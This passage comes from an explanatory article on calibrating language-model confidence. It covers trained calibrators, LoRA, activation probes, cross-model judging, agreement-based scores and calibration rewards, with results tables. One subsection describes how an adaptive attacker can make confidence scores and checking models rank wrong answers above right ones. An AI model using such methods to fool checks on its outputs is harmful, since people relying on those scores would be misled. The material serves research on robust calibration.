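Half of the test examples contained a conflict, so a calibrator that accepted everything should be 50% accurate. Many scores in the table are far lower, probably because each original example is scored as a pair with its altered version, and the pair counts as right only if the calibrator judges both correctly. Scores within a column can still be usefully compared.

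The calibrator trained on replaced answers was almost perfect on that kind of conflict, but scored only 13.6% on ambiguous questions, about the same as the model's own confidence. It had probably learned to spot the replacements, such as a random name that didn't fit its passage, rather than to detect disagreement. Training on ambiguous questions transferred much better, even with only 5,000 pairs of training examples compared with 36,000 for replaced answers, so realistic examples seem to help more than a large number of artificial ones.

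Training on all three kinds gave the best average, but that calibrator still scored 33 points lower on ambiguous questions than the one trained only on them. This may be because the artificial examples made up most of the combined training set.

The calibrator trained on ordinary questions did worse than no calibrator. Chen and colleagues suggest this was because they had trained it on questions from the base model's training data, where the model was right 80% of the time, compared with 52% on the test questions.

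They also edited passages so that they no longer supported the answer, for example by changing "won" to "did not win". When they negated every sentence containing the answer, the base model still gave that answer 71% of the time. Across all such edits, the ordinary calibrator's confidence fell in only 30–40% of cases.

### What if an attacker adapts to the calibrator?

All of these tests use a fixed set of misleading inputs. A real attacker can keep trying new ones and may learn which answers the calibrator accepts. Training the calibrator on the latest attack helps against that attack, but the calibrator is also a trained model that misjudges some inputs, and the attacker can look for those.

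Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, studied models that answer questions about images. They found that an attacker could make nearly all the confidence scores they tested rank wrong answers above right ones, without changing the answers. Probes they trained to resist the attack became less informative, and a separate checking model was reliable only until the attacker gained access to it. A system under attack could even be less accurate than one that accepted every answer.

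Making the base model's answers more robust may not protect its confidence scores. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (2024) found that attacks could make confidence scores unreliable without lowering accuracy, even for classifiers trained to resist attacks on their answers. The paper proposes calculating a guaranteed upper limit on the calibration error for attacks up to a given strength. An ordinary calibrator has no such guarantee, even if it performed well against earlier attacks.

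## Is a large language model the best judge of its own answers?

A large language model can act as its own calibrator. The developer shows it a question and an answer, asks whether the answer is correct, and compares the probabilities it gives to the two possible replies:

c = p("yes") / (p("yes") + p("no"))

This works without any training, and researchers call the untrained version P(True). To train it, the developer collects correctness labels as before, writes each one as "yes" or "no" after the question and answer, and fine-tunes a copy of the model to predict that word. The calibrator reads the text, so nobody has to design a list of features. Unlike a random forest, which can learn that answers about long passages are often wrong, it can also draw on its earlier training, where it may have learned that the capital of Australia is Canberra and not Sydney.

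Retraining billions of weights would be expensive, so most researchers use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It leaves each large weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W + BA, where B has r columns and A has r rows

Some versions also multiply BA by a constant. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and r = 8, training changes 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The developer can switch the additions off to get the base model's answers and switch them on to get its confidence.

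### A thousand marked answers

Kapoor and colleagues compared three ways to build such a calibrator, using LLaMA-2 7B and 13B, Mistral 7B, and the chat versions of all three. The first was a probe on the unchanged model's final layer. The second added LoRA to the probe, so that training could also change the activations. The third used LoRA and asked the model in words whether the answer was correct. They trained the calibrators on about 20,000 answers from 16 datasets and tested them on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. In one version of the test, they removed the options, so the model had to write its own answer.

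The probe beat untrained methods when the options were shown. For written answers, LoRA with the question in words worked best. Training on a thousand marked answers was almost as useful as training on 20,000. A more capable model was no substitute for this training, because the ECE of the untrained methods didn't improve as the models became more accurate. Even the best untrained model was much worse at ranking its answers than the weakest fine-tuned one.

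To find out what the calibrator had learned, Kapoor and colleagues replaced the answers in its training data with wrong options but kept the original correctness labels. A calibrator trained on this data could learn which questions the base model tended to get right, but not how to recognize a right answer. It did about as well as the probe, but clearly worse than the calibrator trained on the real answers. Much of the original calibrator's skill therefore came from recognizing hard questions, and the rest from judging the answer.

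A large language model is not obviously the best judge of its own answers. Mistral 7B ranked LLaMA-2 7B's answers by how likely they were to be correct better than LLaMA-2 7B did. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* had instead suggested that models are at their best when judging their own answers.

### Can another model do as well?

Xiao and colleagues tested this with larger models. They fine-tuned Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict whether each model's answers to MMLU questions were right. Some calibrators saw only the question, while others also saw the full response:

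| Calibrator | Base model | Accuracy, question only | AUROC, question only | Accuracy, with response | AUROC, with response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Llama | 77.6% | 0.747 | 80.7% | 0.788 |
| Qwen | Llama | 78.2% | 0.753 | 84.4% | 0.875 |
| Qwen | Qwen | 83.1% | 0.763 | 84.6% | 0.838 |
| Llama | Qwen | 82.8% | 0.732 | 84.4% | 0.784 |

The two calibrators predicted Llama's correctness about equally well when given only the question. Their AUROCs of 0.747 and 0.753 are better evidence of this than their accuracies of 77.6% and 78.2%, because Llama was right on 78.3% of MMLU questions and a calibrator that always predicted "correct" would have had about the same accuracy.

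Qwen led by 0.031 in AUROC when predicting its own correctness and by 0.006 when predicting Llama's. The difference could reflect a little self-knowledge, or it could be chance, since each AUROC has a standard error of roughly 0.01 with about 3,500 test questions.

When the calibrators could read the response, Qwen judged Llama's answers far better than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, since it answered 83.5% of MMLU questions correctly. A calibrator that can work out the right answer can check the response against it. Within the Gemma 3 family, a 4-billion-parameter calibrator judged its own answers with 68.7% accuracy, while a 27-billion-parameter one judged the same answers with 83.1% accuracy.

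Self-judgment can also be biased. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models were generally more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when it appeared as the user's. For one group of wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when the answer came from the user but as high as 60% when it came from the model. Presenting the answer as someone else's may help an untrained judge.

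### Learning from eight models' records

If a calibrator doesn't need to judge its own answers, it can learn from many models at once. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on correctness labels for answers from eight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The prompt named the model that had produced each answer. They compared this general calibrator with copies of Qwen3-8B that were each trained on one model's answers.

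For Llama3.1-8B's answers to MMLU questions, the general calibrator's AUROC was 0.890, compared with 0.857 for the calibrator trained only on Llama3.1-8B. The general calibrator had a higher AUROC for all eight models, by an average of 0.041. It even beat the Qwen3-8B calibrator trained on that model's own answers, by 0.867 to 0.835.

The general calibrator learned from about 80,000 marked answers, compared with 10,000 for each of the others, and trained for eight times as many steps. When Xiao and colleagues trained both kinds of calibrator until they stopped improving, the general one reached an AUROC of 0.912 for Llama3.1-8B and the other reached 0.894. Longer training closed almost half of the gap. The remaining gain is useful to anyone who already has marked answers from several models, because the same questions and reference answers work for all of them.

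The general calibrator also worked on models it had never seen. On Phi-3-mini, it achieved an AUROC of 0.876, better than the 0.853 of a calibrator trained on that model's own answers. On Qwen3-32B, the general and model-specific calibrators performed almost equally well. Using a general calibrator could save a developer from having to mark many new answers when the base model changes.

A developer who can't fine-tune a calibrator can instead prompt a model with similar past questions, the base model's answers to them, and labels showing whether those answers were correct. With five such examples, Qwen3-32B's AUROC for Gemma3-27B's answers rose from 0.725 to 0.796. The smaller Qwen3-8B didn't benefit. The general calibrator scored higher, at 0.865, and took an eighth of a second per answer, compared with about 2.6 seconds for the prompting method.

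### Question, answer and phrasing

Xiao and colleagues separated the sources of the calibrators' skill by showing them different amounts of text. These are the AUROCs for Llama3.1-8B's answers:

| What the calibrator sees | Trained on one model | Trained on eight models |
|---|---|---|
| Question | 0.735 | 0.781 |
| Question and chosen option | 0.810 | 0.852 |
| Question and full response | 0.857 | 0.890 |

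The question alone accounts for about two thirds of the single-model calibrator's advantage over guessing. The chosen option adds 0.075 and the rest of the response another 0.047.

Xiao and colleagues attribute that last gain to phrasing, such as the difference between "4" and "I believe the answer is 4". But the responses averaged 198 tokens, and many of those to mathematics questions contained worked reasoning, so part of the gain may come from spotting mistakes in the reasoning rather than from phrasing.

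The general calibrator works almost as well without the name of the model that gave the answer. When Xiao and colleagues removed the name from the version whose only other inputs were the question and the chosen option, its AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.847. That is still well above the single-model calibrator's 0.810, so most of what the general calibrator learned seems to apply across language models.

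### A new dataset still needs some labels

The general calibrator moved more easily to new models than to new questions. Xiao and colleagues trained it on MMLU and tested it on TriviaQA:

| Calibrator | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| P(True), untrained | 0.839 | 0.155 |
| Single-model calibrator trained on TriviaQA | 0.895 | 0.023 |
| General calibrator trained on MMLU | 0.896 | 0.105 |
| The same, rescaled with 5% of the TriviaQA data | 0.896 | 0.031 |

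The scores ranked answers as well as those of a calibrator trained on TriviaQA, but they matched actual accuracy poorly. Rescaling the scores with about 700 labelled answers corrected most of the mismatch.

Training on both datasets improved the ranking on both. For Llama3.1-8B's answers to TriviaQA, the AUROC was 0.910, compared with 0.905 for a general calibrator trained only on TriviaQA. But the ECE rose from 0.029 to 0.046, so even a calibrator trained on the dataset it is tested on may need rescaling.

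ECE also depends on how the calibrator is trained. For a calibrator of Qwen2.5-7B's answers, reducing the number of examples per training step from 16 to 1 raised the ECE from 0.025 to 0.146, although the calibrator's accuracy rose from 79.2% to 81.0%. Choosing between these settings by accuracy alone would therefore have produced much worse-calibrated probabilities.

### Do a model's activations contain private information?

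Probe studies seem to support the idea that a model's activations contain information about whether its answers are right. *The Confidence Manifold* tested 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, a probe of Qwen2-7B's activations had an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.64 for the same model's P(True). On three other, more ordinary datasets, probes and P(True) were about equal. The TruthfulQA gap suggests that activations can contain signs of an error that the model's stated judgment misses. But the answers came from the dataset, not from the models, so it isn't clear how well these probes would detect a model's own mistakes.

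*Shared Doubt* (2026) trained a probe on answers in one language and found that it could predict correctness in other languages, including some with different scripts, so the probe can't be relying only on the wording of one language. The signal was strongest in the middle layers.

Liu and colleagues' detector beat text-only classifiers on new datasets, but those classifiers were weak baselines. The detector used the activations of Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, while the most elaborate classifier was a fine-tuned text encoder, which probably contained much less knowledge of the answers than Xiao and colleagues' calibrators.

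These results don't settle whether a model is its own best judge, because a probe can beat its model's stated confidence, or a weak text-based predictor, and still do no better than a probe of another model. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) compared probes of different models. It gave the same questions to Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B and trained probes on each model's activations at the end of the question. Each probe predicted whether one particular model would answer correctly, either the model whose activations it used or a different one.

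Across all the questions, a model's own activations had no consistent advantage. Ashuach and colleagues suspected that the models were too alike for this test to detect an advantage, since any two were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions. A probe that perfectly predicted whether Gemma was right would therefore be about 80% accurate for Llama without using any information specific to Llama.

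They then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, a model's own activations now predicted its correctness better than another model's did, in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The lead was small, closing about 5% of the gap between the best other model's AUROC and a perfect score. It was absent in the early layers and grew in the later ones, as one would expect if it came from the model's recall of a particular fact. On mathematics problems there was no advantage, perhaps because any model can detect the difficulty of a calculation from the problem's text. A further test with Qwen-3-32B gave a similar overall pattern.

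This test favors a model's own activations. The probe trained on another model's activations has learned signs that the other model is right, and on these questions, the first model is wrong whenever the other is right. The result is good evidence that activations contain some private information, but the size of the lead overstates how useful that information is in practice.

The two findings are compatible because they cover different sets of questions. Xiao and colleagues measured performance on all questions, where it depends mostly on difficulty shared across models and on knowledge of the subject. Ashuach and colleagues found a small private signal on the minority of factual questions where models differ. If a stronger model is available to act as calibrator, its extra knowledge will usually help more than the private signal. With Qwen and Llama, that knowledge raised AUROC by 0.087.

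Models may have more private information about their behavior than about their correctness. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own answers helped predict its other answers better than explanations from other model families did, even when the other models were stronger. But predicting what a model will answer doesn't show whether the answer is correct.

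### Why confident mistakes are hard to detect from inside

*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) examines what models learn when trained to predict their own accuracy. The study used ten models, most with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic. Before answering, each model had to estimate the probability it would give to the right option.

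They compared these estimates with the models' actual accuracy and with their consistency, which is high when a model puts most of its probability on one option. For M options with probabilities p,

consistency = 1 − H(p) / ln M, where H(p) = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each. Its accuracy is 0.97 if that option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong, but its consistency is 0.88 either way. An estimate based on consistency will therefore be high even when the answer is wrong.

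Training raised the estimates' average correlation with accuracy from 0.04, when the models stated a number without training, to 0.73. Whether the estimates tracked accuracy or consistency more closely depended on the questions. For Qwen3.5-9B, the correlations were 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency on arithmetic problems similar to those in training, but 0.81 and 0.94 on medical topics that were not in its training data. The model was far too confident on many questions where it firmly preferred a wrong option.

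Across all the datasets, the estimates tracked accuracy less and consistency more as the questions became less like the training data. This fits the swapped-answer experiment, where a calibrator learned which kinds of question the base model got right. That knowledge helps only on familiar kinds of question, so on others the estimates depend on how strongly the model prefers an answer. The model may prefer a false answer as strongly as a true one, though another model may not make the same mistake.

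The largest model in these comparisons had 72 billion parameters, and most had fewer than 15 billion. Evidence on the leading models is limited. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six of them on identifying an answer by its author's age and recorded their stated confidence. The correlation between confidence and correctness was only 0.12 for Claude Fable 5 and was negative for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o. This shows that stated confidence can still be a poor guide to correctness in strong models. But the test covered one narrow, unusual task and used no calibrator, so it doesn't show whether these models have useful self-knowledge.

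### What can agreement achieve without labels?

A developer with no answers marked right or wrong can ask the base model the same question several times and see how often the answers agree. This takes a lot of compute if it requires many extra answers for every user. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) moved the extra sampling to the training stage, so the base model answers only once in use. They had it answer each training question at least twice, recorded whether the answers matched, and trained a calibrator to predict a match.

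Two answers say little about one question, but they are informative when pooled. If 100 answers have a score of about 0.9 and a second attempt agrees with 70 of them, the calibrator can lower the score to 0.7. The method works only as far as agreement reflects correctness. Let C be the final score, S the chance that another attempt agrees, and Z the correctness label. At any given score,

|E[Z | C] − C| ≤ |E[S | C] − C| + |E[Z − S | C]|

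More unlabelled questions can shrink the first term on the right but not the second, which is the gap between agreement and accuracy. If a model repeats its answer 90% of the time but is right only 60% of the time, a score that perfectly predicts agreement will be 0.3 too high.

Zollo and colleagues tested nine reasoning models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics and question answering, using 400 questions per dataset for calibration. These are averages over 36 combinations of model and dataset:

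| Confidence score | Labels needed | Extra answers in use | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | No | 0 | 0.197 | 0.655 |
| Confidence stated in words | No | 1 | 0.268 | 0.635 |
| Calibrator trained on agreement | No | 0 | 0.084 | 0.708 |
| Agreement with 100 other answers | No | 100 | 0.090 | 0.836 |
| Calibrator trained on correctness labels | Yes | 0 | 0.051 | 0.732 |

The calibrator trained on agreement, using five answers per question for most of its training, was nearly as good at ranking as the one trained on correctness labels, though training on labels gave the lowest ECE. Sampling 100 extra answers gave a much better ranking than either calibrator, so it may be worth the extra compute for a rare and important question. The labelled calibrator was simple and trained on only a few hundred examples. A fine-tuned language model used as the calibrator might have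 come closer to the ranking from repeated sampling.

A model that keeps giving the same wrong answer looks certain however many times the developer asks, so agreement among its answers doesn't always show that they are right. Liu and colleagues compared their trained detector with semantic entropy, which draws ten extra answers, groups them by meaning and measures how spread out the groups are. On TriviaQA without a supporting passage, where the base model was right 71% of the time, semantic entropy had the higher AUROC, 0.917 against 0.874. On Natural Questions with a passage, its AUROC fell to 0.561, while the detector's was 0.896.

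A second model can catch some of these errors. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, had a second model read the base model's answer and measured how unlikely it found the words. For an answer of T tokens, where qₜ is the second model's probability for token t,

surprise = exp(−(1/T) Σ ln qₜ)

If the second model gives a one-token answer a probability of 0.8, the surprise is 1.25. If the probability is 0.05, the surprise is 20. Calculating the surprise takes one run of the second model, which doesn't have to generate anything.

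The models had between 270 million and 8 billion parameters. On MMLU, the second model's surprise had an average AUROC of 0.73 for detecting errors, compared with 0.59 for the base model's own uncertainty. The method worked even when the second model was the same size as the first. When Qwen2.5-7B read the answers of OLMo-3 7B, its surprise had an AUROC of 0.896, while OLMo's own uncertainty had 0.503, no better than guessing. But on TriviaQA, when Qwen2.5-7B read the answers of a 1-billion-parameter Llama, its surprise had an AUROC of 0.688, while Llama's own uncertainty had 0.810. A developer can't tell without labels which measure will work better, so even a label-free method needs to be checked on a small labeled sample.

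### Training the base model to be better calibrated

The alternative to a separate calibrator is to change the base model so that its own confidence is more reliable. Reinforcement learning for language models usually rewards right answers and treats all wrong ones alike, so a model gets no extra penalty for repeating the same mistake with confidence.

*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) adds a reward for agreement among right answers and disagreement among wrong ones. During training, the model answers each question eight times. Let *a* be the share of the other seven answers that a given answer agrees with. The added reward is *a* if the answer is right and 1 − *a* if it is wrong. Suppose three answers are right and five are wrong. If the five wrong answers are all the same, each agrees with four of the other seven and gets 3/7, or about 0.43. If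 they all differ, each gets 1. The model therefore learns to vary its wrong answers, which makes agreement a better sign of correctness.

They trained Llama-3.1-8B on 10,000 questions from HotpotQA and tested it on that dataset and three others. They compared their method with ordinary reinforcement learning and two methods that reward a model for accurately stating its confidence, Rewarding Doubt and RLCR:

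| Training | Average ECE | Average AUROC | Accuracy on HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.173 | 0.747 | 18.8% |
| Reward for right answers only | 0.186 | 0.767 | 30.8% |
| Rewarding Doubt | 0.197 | 0.777 | 25.7% |
| RLCR | 0.163 | 0.702 | 28.2% |
| Reward for right answers and agreement | 0.108 | 0.834 | 27.0% |

The new reward gave the best confidence scores but lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by 3.8 points compared with rewarding only right answers. Accuracy on the other three datasets stayed close to that of the untrained model. Yu and colleagues also tested models from the Qwen and Mistral families. With Mistral, Rewarding Doubt came close to the new reward on both confidence measures, but it cut accuracy on Natural Questions from 41.9% to 19.3%. Comparing only confidence scores would have missed this serious loss.

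This approach still needs correctness labels for training and several sampled answers to estimate confidence, so it reduces neither labeling nor computation. Its advantage over a calibrator is that training can also improve the answers.

*Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model's confidence for selective prediction more directly. It sorts a set of recent answers by confidence and finds the largest group at the top whose error rate stays within a chosen limit. It then rewards each confidence score by its effect on that selection, rather than by how close the score is to 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one.
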